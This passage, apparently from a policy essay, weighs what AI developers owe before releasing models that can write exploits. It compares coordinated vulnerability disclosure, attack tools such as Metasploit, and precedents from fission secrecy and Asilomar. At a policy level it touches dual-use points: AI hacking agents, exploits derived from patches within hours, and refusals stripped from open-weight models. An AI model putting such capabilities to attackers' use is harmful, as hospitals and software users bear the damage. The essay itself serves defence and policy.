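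Preventability is a matter of degree, since a patch can't protect a scanner too old to receive it. That is a reason to expect less of the developer, but still something. The remaining condition concerns a scientist's role, and the table shows how the paper's six proposed obligations might apply to a developer. The table's entry on withholding information draws on Kuhlau's dissertation. According to The Ethics Blog, she argues there that researchers should occasionally be ready to limit who sees their results.

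| Proposed obligation | For life scientists | Closest equivalent for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent bioterrorism | Beyond their responsibility | Stop all crime that uses AI |
| Help respond to attacks | Beyond their responsibility | Cut off attackers and assist victims |
| Consider harmful implications | Reasonable | Test the model before release |
| Withhold sensitive information | Sometimes reasonable | Delay or restrict the model |
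| Limit access to dangerous material | Reasonable | Vet users and guard the weights |
| Report activities of concern | Reasonable | Tell the authorities about misuse |

The paper's first conclusion also applies to AI developers, since none of them can stop all crime, but its view of responding to attacks does not. A biologist has no control over a terrorist who has read her article, whereas a company that runs its model on its own computers can close an attacker's account and may hold records of what the attacker did. The company can therefore reasonably have a greater duty to respond than the biologist.

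The table also has no obvious place for finding and reporting software flaws. A model that finds flaws for attackers also finds them for the people who write patches, so its developer can often help with defence. A biologist who discovers how to make a virus more dangerous usually can't use the same technique to produce a vaccine. The comparison with biology therefore probably understates what an AI developer owes.

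Kuhlau and colleagues have also proposed a more cautious rule, quoted in *Gain-of-Function Research*, under which a "serious and credible concern" about health or security is enough to oblige scientists to take precautions. OpenAI's announcement on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level would meet this standard, even if nobody could yet call the harm highly probable. David Resnik's milder version calls for reasonable measures against plausible and serious harms.

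Steve Clarke, a critic of such rules, asks why anyone needs them if ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already count the same risks. For a model release, the two approaches should give similar answers if the company counts harm to strangers in full and doesn't treat an unknown probability as zero. A company eager to release may be tempted to undercount that harm and to treat unknown probabilities as zero, which is a practical reason to keep the rule.

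### Software makers, owners and states

Attackers would have no flaws to exploit if software makers had written sound code. These companies sold the flawed software, had years to inspect it and in many cases became rich. System owners who go months without installing a published patch also have little excuse. If AI developers pay to fix the problems both groups leave, software makers may take less care in future.

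These are good reasons to hold software makers and owners responsible, but they don't excuse the AI developer. Makers can't fix flaws they have no means of finding, and until someone writes a patch, owners have nothing to install. Many maintainers of open-source software are volunteers who never sold it to anyone. Patients whose operations are cancelled because of an attack on a hospital had no part in writing or updating its software.

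The main responsibility shifts as the repair progresses. While only the developer knows of a flaw, it has to tell the maker. Once the maker has a clear report and enough time, it has to produce a patch, and once the patch is out, owners who can install it should. A developer therefore needn't wait for every owner to patch before releasing a model, but it can't count a report as useful preparation if the maker had no time to act on it before the release. Where an owner cannot patch at all, much of the responsibility falls on the maker that abandoned the product and on whoever funds the hospital.

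Williams-Jones emphasises that responsibility is spread across the whole research system. That is a fair description, but it can become an excuse if each party waits for the others. It helps to ask what would go undone if one party did nothing. In the developer's case, nobody would learn before release what the new model can do.

Others think defence against crime and foreign spies is the state's job. Citizens pay taxes for it and can vote out a government that does it badly, but they have no say in whether a software company admits their country's water utilities to its early-access programme. It is also uncomfortable to have a private company deciding who counts as a defender.

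This is a strong objection to making developers responsible for national security, and *Taking due care* reaches a similar view of biologists and bioterrorism. It is a weaker objection to asking developers not to increase the danger without warning. Protecting a town from burglars is the job of the police, but a locksmith who makes a new lock pick should still tell them about it. States can act only on what they know, and mostly within their borders. If an American company warns only the American government, a hospital in Nairobi doesn't benefit. Discomfort with private companies choosing which defenders get access is a reason for public rules on access, which would also make the developer's job easier.

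### When holding a model back does harm

Drawing on long experience in the industry, Saxe argues in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that each week a company withholds a model, it denies security engineers a tool that might have found flaws before criminals did. He says defenders were losing badly before AI arrived, and testers hired to break into companies nearly always succeeded. If a shortage of zero-days had been holding attackers back, he argues, AI should by now have caused a surge in successful break-ins, but he sees no evidence of one.

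Saxe hopes that AI can finally give defenders the advantage, with perhaps a hundred agents working for every human security engineer. He thinks this requires a huge amount of invention by junior engineers, students and hobbyists as well as large companies, and that they need access to the models to do it. On this view, withholding a model out of caution also harms people, who never find out that the model could have protected them.

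Saxe points to the absence of a flood of attacks so far, but this is weak evidence about a new model that can do much more than existing ones. Attackers may also be short of labour even if they aren't short of zero-days. A gang that can already break into any company it chooses has limited working hours, and cheap, skilled help would let it attack more companies. Consistent with this, the attackers in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 gained mostly speed and labour from AI.

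But Saxe is right that withholding a model has drawbacks, and a developer has to weigh them. How serious they are depends on how the developer prepares. Reporting flaws before release deprives nobody of anything, and a wide early-access programme gives at least some defenders the model sooner. His complaint applies mainly to long restrictions that keep out the people who would build new defences. If such a restriction would clearly lead to more deaths than it prevented, the developer should lift it, even though harm that a release enables usually weighs more than harm that a delay fails to prevent. Saxe also says he would support locking down a model if the evidence ever justified it.

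### "If we do not release it, others will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that someone else would do the harm anyway in a 1975 paper, which appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover notes that hired killers could say the same. He still thinks the excuse is hard to dismiss for anyone who judges actions by their results, because the results may well be the same whoever takes the job.

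But they often aren't quite the same. The scientist who refuses can do more useful work elsewhere, and a refusal on principle may influence colleagues. He can also criticise weapons research without looking like a hypocrite. Glover pays particular attention to what he calls spirals, in which each person's choice affects what the next person does. For example, a political party that loses votes looks hopeless and so loses more. The same can happen among AI developers. A company that releases a model without preparing gives its rivals a reason to cut their own preparation short. If it prepares publicly, its rivals will find it harder to claim that preparation is impossible.

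Glover admits that such effects don't always decide the matter, for example if the scientist has no influence and a large family to feed. Few leading AI companies could claim to lack influence, since rivals, governments and customers all watch what they do.

People who offer this excuse also tend to overlook timing. If a rival will have an equally capable model in five months, a company that releases its model now brings the attacks forward by five months, time that many hospitals could have used to install patches.

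Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes just one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers all go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total harm, however small his part in any one villager's hunger. By the same reasoning, developers whose models each add slightly to the number of attacks can't excuse themselves by saying that nobody would notice the difference one model makes.

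He treats voting differently because an election has a sharp threshold. Once a candidate has more than enough votes to win, one more changes nothing. Some attacks may work like this. A criminal who needs one capable model gains a great deal from the first, and perhaps only a lower price from the fifth. The excuse is therefore stronger for a developer that arrives late with a model no better than those already available to everyone. It is weak for the first developer to release a capable model, which is also the most likely to use it because it claims to fear its rivals.

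Glover doesn't think it helps to ask instead what would happen if every company released models without preparing defences. A company could describe its action as "releasing when a rival would have released anyway", and the answer would be the same as before. He gives more weight to fairness when one person's idleness makes others work harder, as when someone stops pushing a stalled car. A developer that reports no flaws and waits for its competitors to get the internet patched does something similar. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary of the paper for students, adds that people who care about fairness would object even if nobody had to push harder.

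Another option is to keep one's hands clean, an idea Glover takes from the Russian novelist Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies might rule the world, but not through him. Glover respects the character of people who live this way but doubts the principle, because others may suffer as a result. A developer would have kept its hands clean in this sense if it had shelved its model, told no one about the flaws the model had found and watched a less careful rival release a similar one, but the hospitals would have been better off if it had reported the flaws.

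Companies that excuse a release by saying a rival will soon release an equally capable model have shown, at most, that withholding their own would do little good. They still have reason to prepare defences, because the rival won't have reported the flaws that their model can find. If equally capable models really are on the way, patches written now will protect people from all of them, which gives the developer more reason to prepare.

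### Refraining from release and helping defenders

A developer has a duty not to release a model that enables cyberattacks without preparing defences, and may also have a duty to help defenders in general. People often confuse the two, but the first comes from endangering others and the second from being able to protect them. The locksmith could fulfil the first duty by never selling her pick, since she would then endanger no one and have nothing to prepare for. She might still have a duty to tell the lock makers what she has discovered, because she could protect the whole town with a phone call.

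Developers have a duty not to release these models without preparing defences because the release creates a risk. This makes the duty fairly strict, since a company that can't prepare in time can wait or release less. The developer owes the duty to the people it endangers, so donating to a museum wouldn't make up for exposing hospitals to attack. The arguments about consent and enabling harm support this duty, as does the argument that it is fair for developers to pay for precautions out of their profits. The duty is weaker if the attacker's free choice or a rival's release reduces the developer's share in the harm.

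A general duty to help defenders comes from being able to help at modest cost. It would apply to a developer that keeps its best model in-house and to a wealthy software company that has no model. It leaves more freedom about whom to help and how much to spend than a duty that comes from enabling attacks. The attacker's free choice doesn't weaken it, because it doesn't depend on the helper having contributed to the crime. But the objection that defence is the job of states weakens it, at least where states are doing that job.

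OpenAI's $1 billion initiative for those who protect power grids and water systems could serve either duty. To the extent that it helps utilities withstand attacks that people might carry out with OpenAI's own models, it is part of what the company owes for releasing them. Any further help is closer to good citizenship. A company could be a very good citizen and still fail in its stricter duty, for example if it funded university security courses but released a model while hundreds of flaws remained unreported.

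### Careless and reckless releases

Two developers can do the same thing and deserve different judgements because of what they knew. Suppose both release equally capable models without helping anyone prepare, and criminals use both models to shut down hospitals. The patients are equally badly off. But if only one company had a test report describing exactly this attack, and knew that a month of reporting flaws would have prevented much of it, that company was reckless, because it decided that the patients' safety wasn't worth a month's work.

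A company can also release a model knowing the risk is serious without being reckless. It may have compared the likely harm from releasing with the likely harm from waiting, taken the easy precautions and honestly concluded that defenders needed the model now. If that conclusion turns out to be wrong, the company made a mistake, perhaps a careless one, but it still took the people at risk seriously.

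For this reason, it is better to judge each precaution separately than to judge the release as a whole. Even a company that knows the danger may have a defensible reason not to delay a release by a year, but it may be reckless if it doesn't send a browser maker the exploit its own staff already have, because sending it takes almost no effort.

Acknowledging a danger doesn't by itself protect anyone from it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) reviewed 54 research papers that present AI agents for breaking into computer systems. Of these, 57% mentioned that others could misuse the agent, but only 15% reported a concrete measure against it, while 91% described how the researchers had protected their own experiment, for instance by isolating the agent from other machines. Some researchers may have taken precautions they didn't report, and a prototype usually adds less to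 attackers' abilities than a new leading model. The pattern is still troubling, because researchers who know how to contain an agent in the laboratory can't easily claim that they never thought about containing it elsewhere.

Deliberate ignorance is closer to recklessness than to carelessness. A manager who cancels a test because she expects an awkward result already suspects the danger and is choosing not to learn how serious it is. Similarly, a company can't use ignorance as an excuse if its testers' reports never reached the people who set the release date because senior staff had made it known that they didn't want to see them. The company was careless, however, if the reports went astray through bad organisation.

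## What computer security expects before a flaw or an attack tool is published

Someone who finds a flaw in another company's software faces a smaller version of the AI developer's problem. Publishing the flaw lets system owners protect themselves but also lets criminals use it, while keeping quiet leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds it. Security researchers have argued about this for more than thirty years, and most now practise coordinated disclosure. People who want AI developers to prepare defences before a release often cite this practice as the model.

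### Full disclosure and its critics

In the 1990s many researchers favoured full disclosure, which meant publishing every detail of a flaw at once, often with a working exploit. They feared that if a flaw stayed secret, the product's maker would leave it unfixed for years, because repairs cost money and no customer was complaining, and criminals would find it in that time. Publication embarrassed the maker into acting and let owners switch off the faulty feature until it was fixed.

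Opponents of publishing exploits feared that it would enable attacks by people who could never have written an exploit themselves. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, made this case in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), after a series of attacks by worms, programs that spread by themselves between computers. He blamed researchers for publishing instructions for exploiting flaws. But slow patching also deserves a good share of the blame, because Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw behind Code Red, one of the worms he named, about a month before that worm appeared.

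CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between finders and makers, used to keep unpatched flaws to itself, as Luening (2000) reported for CNET. In October 2000 CERT/CC (2000) announced a compromise: it would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Some critics thought this too slow. Government Technology quotes Allan Paller, research director of a security training institute, saying that "the bad guys don't need 45 days". CERT/CC also said it left exploits out of its notices because, in its experience, few people benefit from having them and many more suffer when others use them maliciously.

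Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted publication deadlines out of frustration. Its researchers had spent over a decade letting software makers choose when a flaw was published. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). The team uses the term "coordinated disclosure" only for that older arrangement, but most people now also use it for private reporting with a deadline.

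### The rules finders follow now

Finders still disagree about how long to wait. The table compares the rules of CERT/CC and Project Zero with those in VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

| Finder | Time the maker gets | If a patch arrives in time | If attackers already exploit the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | No separate period for installing it | Probably less, with no fixed period |
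| Google Project Zero | 90 days | Details follow 30 days after the patch | 7 days |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | The patch counts as publication | 7 days |

The last column shows the most important exception. Secrecy can't protect users from people who already have the exploit, but a public warning lets owners disconnect a machine or watch it more closely.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows extensions to its 45-day deadline if the fix requires a change to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. According to the policy, the centre doesn't set a shorter deadline for everyone because large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet, and a tighter limit wouldn't make them work faster.

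Project Zero extends the deadline by up to 14 days if the maker commits to releasing the patch in that time. It has granted longer extensions in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest, to 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of processor chips.

Makers usually meet these deadlines. Of 1,927 flaws that Project Zero handled between February 2015 and July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the 14-day grace period. The team published the remaining 60 without a patch. It argues that publishing unpatched flaws helps attackers very little, because a report normally covers only one of several flaws that an attacker must combine, and anyone able to supply the rest could find flaws without help. Project Zero is defending its own policy, and it assumes that turning a report into an attack takes skill that few people have.

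Phone makers can be slow to add a chip company's fix to their own software, a delay that Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, calls the "upstream patch gap". To shorten it, Project Zero began a trial in July 2025 in which it announces each report within about a week. The notice names the product, its maker and the deadline but gives no technical details, so phone makers know that a fix is coming and attackers learn almost nothing.

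In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Bruce Schneier expressed mixed feelings about the change. A notice that doesn't indicate a flaw's severity might alarm customers for no reason, and Google competes with many of the companies it names. Willis accepts that some makers will get unwelcome attention for flaws that only they can fix, but says they are now a minority.

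### Why the best deadline is neither zero nor never

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) examines how long someone who finds a flaw should wait before disclosing it. In its economic model, a public body sets a protected period and a software maker then decides when to release its patch. The maker pays for the patch but suffers only part of the harm from attacks, so if left alone it works more slowly than would be best for everyone.

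Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that a patch costs the maker $3.6 million divided by the number of days it takes, so a faster patch costs more. While the flaw is secret, a few attackers find it for themselves and do $1,000 of damage a day. Once it is public, attackers do $16,000 of damage a day. The damage stops when the patch arrives. The maker bears a quarter of it, for instance through lost customers.

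With no deadline, a maker that takes *t* days pays 3,600,000/*t* for the patch and 250*t* for its share of the damage. Its total cost is lowest at 120 days. If it had to pay for all the damage, the second term would be 1,000*t* and it would finish in 60 days, which is when the total cost to everyone is lowest.

| When the flaw becomes public | Patch arrives | Cost of patch | Damage from attacks | Total |
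|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Day 30 | $120,000 | $480,000 | $600,000 |
| Day 20 | Day 30 | $120,000 | $180,000 | $300,000 |
| Day 60 | Day 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Only with the patch | Day 120 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |

Under a 60-day deadline, the maker finishes the patch on day 60, because each further day would cost it $4,000, a quarter of the public damage, and save it less than $1,000 in patching costs. A 20-day deadline does more harm than good in this example, because the maker still needs until day 30 and users spend ten days exposed to everyone who read the announcement.

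The best patch date depends on how easily attackers can find the flaw themselves. If the damage while the flaw was secret were $4,000 a day instead of $1,000, the best date would move from day 60 to day 30. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which presents a later model, likewise finds that disclosure can be the best policy only if it costs attackers little to search for zero-days. Attackers who would soon have found a flaw anyway gain little from reading about it.

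The example also assumes, optimistically, that everyone installs the patch on the day it appears. *Network Security*, an economic study of the software maker's choices, accounts for customers who don't install it. A finder who wants to protect people who patch late therefore has a reason to withhold details for a while after the patch is released, as Project Zero does for 30 days.

### What happened when finders published

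Records of real flaws support the claim that software makers release patches sooner when a flaw is published. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) combined data from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws. It found that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. A maker with a 2% chance of releasing a patch each day would then have a chance of nearly 5%, and the average wait would fall from 50 days to a little over 20. Open-source projects released patches faster than companies selling closed software.

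Publishing a flaw immediately has mixed effects on attacks. Ransbotham and Mitra (2011), in *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, studied security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company. When people who found flaws published them immediately, attacks began sooner and reached slightly more of the possible targets, but the total number of attacks was slightly lower. The total may have been lower because the warning also prompted defenders to act, though those who patched slowly would still have been worse off.

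Patches can also set off attacks, because attackers can use them to locate the flaws being fixed. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, found that attacks spiked when a software maker patched a flaw that nobody had yet published.

Eric Rescorla raised a more basic doubt in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). According to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), he found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws makes software substantially better. If a program contains thousands of flaws, it might be better not to look for them, because removing one leaves attackers with plenty of others, while announcing it gives them a way into every unpatched machine.

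The strength of Rescorla's doubt depends on how often attackers find the same flaws as researchers. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied a private collection of exploits and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, estimated a yearly rate of 15 to 20% for the software they examined. At the lower rate, the doubt is quite strong, since a flaw left alone would usually stay secret. At the higher rates, a software maker with dozens of unrepaired flaws should expect attackers to find several each year.

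### Attack tools

A model that writes exploits on request is more like a hacking tool than a single flaw, and security researchers are much more permissive about publishing tools. The best-known example is Metasploit, a free toolkit that H. D. Moore released in 2003. It collects exploits in a standard form, so a user can choose a target, an exploit and what to do after breaking in. Before Metasploit, an attacker often had to find someone else's code, work out what it did and fix it.

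Moore's supporters argue that security testers need the same tools as attackers. A tester who breaks into a server can persuade a sceptical manager to pay for repairs, and can check afterwards that the patch worked. Skilled criminals share exploits anyway, so a public toolkit mostly helps people who didn't have one. Critics reply that those people include unskilled criminals. A new exploit may also appear in the toolkit while many owners are still testing the patch.

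Criminals find public attack tools useful. Recorded Future, a security company, tracked more than 10,000 servers that controlled malicious software in 2020. It linked 13.5% of them to Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool that criminals often pirate, and 10.5% to Metasploit. These figures don't measure how many attacks the tools caused, because some of the servers may have belonged to legitimate testers, and criminals without Metasploit might have used something else.

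Researchers who build AI hacking agents have largely kept the habit of publishing. Of the 54 papers that Happe and Cito reviewed, 39% came with public code, and another 11% included attack prompts but not the full code. Researchers said in only 7% of the papers that they had withheld the code for security reasons or limited access to it. The most common justification, given in 72% of the papers, was the shortage of security testers or the wish to "democratize" security. Fewer than a third of the papers included advice for defenders, and most of that advice was generic.

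Security conferences have begun to ask more of authors. Happe and Cito list six that state ethics requirements for 2026 and may reject papers that ignore them. One of these, USENIX Security, requires authors either to describe their precautions or to list the risks they have not addressed. Authors can still publish an attack tool under this rule, but they have to explain why.

Some researchers want attack tools to be built but not published. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that a shortage of skilled attackers used to protect most organisations, and that AI is ending that shortage. They think defenders must build their own AI attackers, since criminals can strip the safeguards from open-weight models. But they would confine these agents to audited test networks and pass what the agents learn to others that can only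 defend.

Tolerance of Metasploit is a weak precedent for releasing a model like Astra. Metasploit consists mainly of exploits for flaws that somebody has already reported, and its maintainers can decide when to add each one. A model can write an exploit for a flaw that the model's developer has never heard of. The software's maker has had no chance to patch that flaw, so the usual defence of Metasploit, that careful owners can protect themselves by updating, doesn't apply.

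### Where a model differs from a flaw

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn AI researchers against simply adopting computer security's norm of openness. They argue that whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on what attackers could have learned anyway, how well each side can use the information, and whether a fix exists and can spread. A software maker can write one patch and send it to millions of machines, but many harmful uses of AI have no such remedy. If someone uses AI to make convincing fake videos, for example, no update can stop people from trusting what they see.

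Models that enable cyberattacks undermine other conditions that coordinated disclosure relies on, even though this objection seems not to apply to them because their victims run software that can be patched.

Someone who finds one flaw usually knows whom to tell, but a model can expose flaws in thousands of products, including some whose makers went bankrupt years ago. Its developer can search the most important programs for flaws before release, as OpenAI did with Linux. But it can't list every flaw that customers will find in the software they choose to examine, so it can't start a 90-day disclosure period for all of them.

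Keeping a flaw secret also helps only if attackers are unlikely to find it before the patch is ready. The 2017 estimates of rediscovery come from a period when most of the searching was done by people, whose habits and interests differed. Two attackers who give the same model the same code may well find many of the same flaws in the same week. If access to the model is also cheap, a private report no longer gives the software's maker much of a head start over attackers.

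Users need time to install a patch before attackers turn it into an exploit. Landolt and colleagues, whose paper is mainly a game-theoretic study of model release, say that producing an exploit from a patch used to take days or weeks and now takes hours. Astra's results on old V8 flaws suggest the same. Withholding a flaw's details for a month after the patch does little to stop an attacker who can work them out from the patch the same day.

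Project Zero's defence of publishing unpatched flaws is also much weaker if a model can find the other flaws an attack needs and combine them with the published one. In 2019 the team could reasonably say that anyone able to complete an attack from one of its reports had little need of the report.

The incentives also differ. A researcher at Project Zero gains little by publishing on day 60 rather than day 90, so software makers can usually trust her to keep to the deadline, whereas an AI developer loses sales every day it waits. Its release date also becomes a deadline for software makers who never agreed to it and may not know the model exists. People who want to leave the waiting period to the developer's judgement need to account for this conflict of interest.

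### Disclosure periods in 2026

Despite all this, the main public disclosure periods have hardly changed in 2026. Project Zero reported nine flaws to Apple on 30 October 2026 and gave it until 28 January 2027, the usual 90 days. CERT/CC still has its 45-day rule.

Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of the team's reports, showed 57 fixes by 3 November for flaws reported in 2026, with a median repair time of 42 days. This figure somewhat understates repair times because it leaves out the slowest repairs, which are still unfinished. The developers of FreeType, open-source font-drawing software, fixed four flaws, each within four days. Six reports were overdue, and five of those concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products, so even a wealthy company can miss deadlines set by its own security team.

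For 46 of the 57 fixes, the list doesn't give the date the first user's device received the protection. The 42 days therefore measure how long makers take to write a fix, and are often a poor guide to when users become safe.

System owners have faced emergency deadlines. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that in May the American cyber agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch a zero-day in Ivanti's device-management software. The newsletter also reports that the US government's vulnerability database had marked 29,000 backlogged entries as "Not Scheduled". In August *Policy Pulse* described an AI system at the security company Mandiant that found more than 100 critical flaws in two days while helping one client.

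The economic model helps show why finders might hesitate to change their deadlines. If attackers find flaws more easily, the best deadline gets shorter. If AI also made patches much cheaper, it would get shorter still. In the earlier example, quadrupling the damage during the secret period and cutting the cost of the patch to a quarter would bring the ideal deadline down to day 15. But a maintainer who receives hundreds of reports has to read and test every patch, even if AI drafted it. The hundredth patch may then cost more than the first, which is a reason to allow more time.

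A single deadline can't suit both a small project with hundreds of reports to handle and a flaw that others can easily find. If a finder sends the project 300 reports on Monday with 90 days for each, all 300 deadlines fall on the same day. It would be better to report the dangerous flaws first, agree on a pace for the rest and keep the short deadline for flaws that a widely available model can easily find. Anthropic waits 45 days after a patch before publishing details, compared with Project Zero's 30, which may also help slightly when users are slow to install patches.

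### What carries over to a model release

An AI developer that already knows about a flaw has almost the same duty as any other finder to tell the software's maker first. Because releasing the model will give many people the means to find the flaw again, the developer must report it early enough for it to be repaired before the release. Finders also customarily help with repairs, and AI developers should do the same. Project Zero often suggests a patch and works with maintainers to check it, and a developer with a model that drafts patches can do this at far greater scale.

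For flaws that nobody has found, the nearest equivalent is to warn people early about the model. Project Zero's 2025 notices show how to warn people without helping attackers. OpenAI gave a similar warning on 7 August, 27 days before releasing Astra, when it announced that the model might reach the Critical level. That is shorter than any of the three standard periods for one ordinary flaw, although OpenAI's safeguards and limits on access also gave defenders some protection after the release. A hospital could use such a warning to install overdue patches and check its backups, but a software maker couldn't repair a flaw it didn't know about.

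The exception for flaws already under attack has a counterpart for AI models. If criminals can freely use an equally capable model, keeping a new one from defenders protects nobody, and the developer should widen defenders' access quickly. This doesn't by itself justify giving the model to everyone, because publishing a flaw early tells system owners what to fix, whereas an unrestricted release might mostly give more criminals a cheaper way to attack them.

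Fixed periods are the hardest of these expectations to apply to AI models. Ninety days made sense when one maker had one flaw to repair and the finder could safely publish afterwards. A model can find flaws in software written after its release, so the repairs will never all be finished. The expectation of eventual full publication is also hard to apply, especially to an open-weight release, where the developer can't publish a summary now and hold back the dangerous details until later.

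Coordinated disclosure doesn't let software makers veto the publication of a flaw, and they shouldn't be able to veto model releases either. If a maker tells Project Zero that it won't fix a flaw, the team publishes the details. An AI developer that has sent a clear report, offered a patch and waited a reasonable time needn't hold its model back indefinitely because a company doesn't reply. But the company's customers may not know that it hasn't replied, so the developer should at least warn them and, where it can, prevent public users from exploiting that flaw with the model.

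## What biology and nuclear physics did about dangerous results

Disclosure rules in computer security are based on the assumption that someone can write a patch. Physicists in 1939, geneticists in the 1970s and influenza researchers in 2011 faced dangerous knowledge for which nobody had an equally quick remedy, and each group tried some form of delay. To judge how far their example applies to AI developers, we need to know who imposed each delay, what had to be ready before it ended, what its drawbacks were and whether researchers kept to it.

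### The attempt to keep fission secret

Fission is the splitting of an atom's nucleus. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases particles called neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction that might power a reactor or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard feared a chain-reaction bomb before anyone had discovered fission. In 1935, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work and disliked the idea of secrecy.

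News of fission reached New York in January 1939, and Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it quiet. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men believed they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the danger was real and taking precautions. An AI developer that can't rule out a dangerous ability in its model has to choose between these two approaches.

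By March the Columbia physicists had found that fission releases neutrons. They sent their papers to a journal, then reluctantly agreed to delay printing. Szilard's friends cabled the French team led by Frédéric Joliot to suggest that everyone delay printing too. Under the plan, physicists would submit papers as usual, so that the journals could certify who was first, but only cooperating laboratories in four countries would see the results. Two prominent British physicists and a rival American group promised support.

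Joliot refused to keep his results secret. He believed in open science, doubted that every laboratory would comply, and worried that his team would lose credit and the money it needed to develop nuclear power. As far as he knew, the proposal came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group, and Fermi had written to him in February without mentioning secrecy. In April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, and the Columbia physicists published too. Weart concludes that the French results prompted official research programmes in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

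A second attempt to keep fission research secret, in 1940, worked better. Fermi and a colleague had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so would suit a reactor. Fermi thought it absurd to hide this but kept quiet when a senior colleague asked him to. German scientists later mismeasured carbon's absorption, abandoned it and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never got enough of. In June two physicists at Berkeley, who hadn't seen the connection with fission, published the first step towards making plutonium. Other scientists protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to have a committee of scientists review fission papers before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. The government had declined to act and told the physicists to censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

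After the first French paper, Fermi argued that there was no secret left to keep. He was wrong, because the later carbon measurement could still have helped Germany a great deal. AI developers who say that attackers can already get what they need from rival models could be making the same mistake.

But secrecy did not protect cities from a bomb. It could only delay the people trying to build one, and any country with good laboratories could eventually repeat the experiments. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* reports that former members of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, later argued that there was "no secret to be kept". The 1940 arrangement also depended on the war. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier.

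The physicists took seriously what individuals would lose by withholding their work. Szilard pointed out that a young researcher without a reputation gave up the most by not publishing, and suggested a fund to compensate such people. Breit promised to eventually publish the withheld papers with their original dates. A small AI company that delays its only product is in a similar position to the young researcher, and a rule that makes no allowance for this will probably meet resistance like Joliot's.

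### Asilomar and safeguards that match the risk

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Some of them feared that bacteria carrying this recombinant DNA might escape and spread disease. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in certain experiments. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues record in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that scientists from around the world then met in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide what to do next.

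Scientists at the Asilomar conference agreed that most research on recombinant DNA should resume, provided that the containment matched the estimated risk as closely as possible. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of containment and a group of experiments that should be postponed.

| Estimated risk | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
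|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New organisms that seem no more harmful than the originals | Staff-only access, enclosed cabinets for work that produces spray |
| Moderate | A real chance of causing disease or ecological damage | Air pressure that keeps germs in, and bacteria that multiply poorly outside |
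| High | Possible severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated waste and rigorously tested bacteria |
| Too serious for now | Toxin genes, DNA from highly dangerous microbes, some large-scale work | None good enough yet |

The participants admitted that they would at first have to estimate risks partly by intuition, so they wanted to start with stricter precautions and adjust them as evidence came in. Some of the weakened bacteria they were counting on didn't exist yet. They agreed to share these bacteria with all interested researchers once they were available, and said that anyone relying on them must first confirm by testing that they were weak.

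This is the closest precedent for asking AI developers to prepare defences before a release. A release board could grade a model, decide which defences that grade requires, check that they work and hold the release until they do. OpenAI's High and Critical grades already resemble the Asilomar levels. Developers may find the table's last row harder to accept, since it covers work that no existing safeguard can adequately contain. Releasing the weights of a model that can write zero-day exploits for well-defended systems might belong in that row, because users could remove its refusals.

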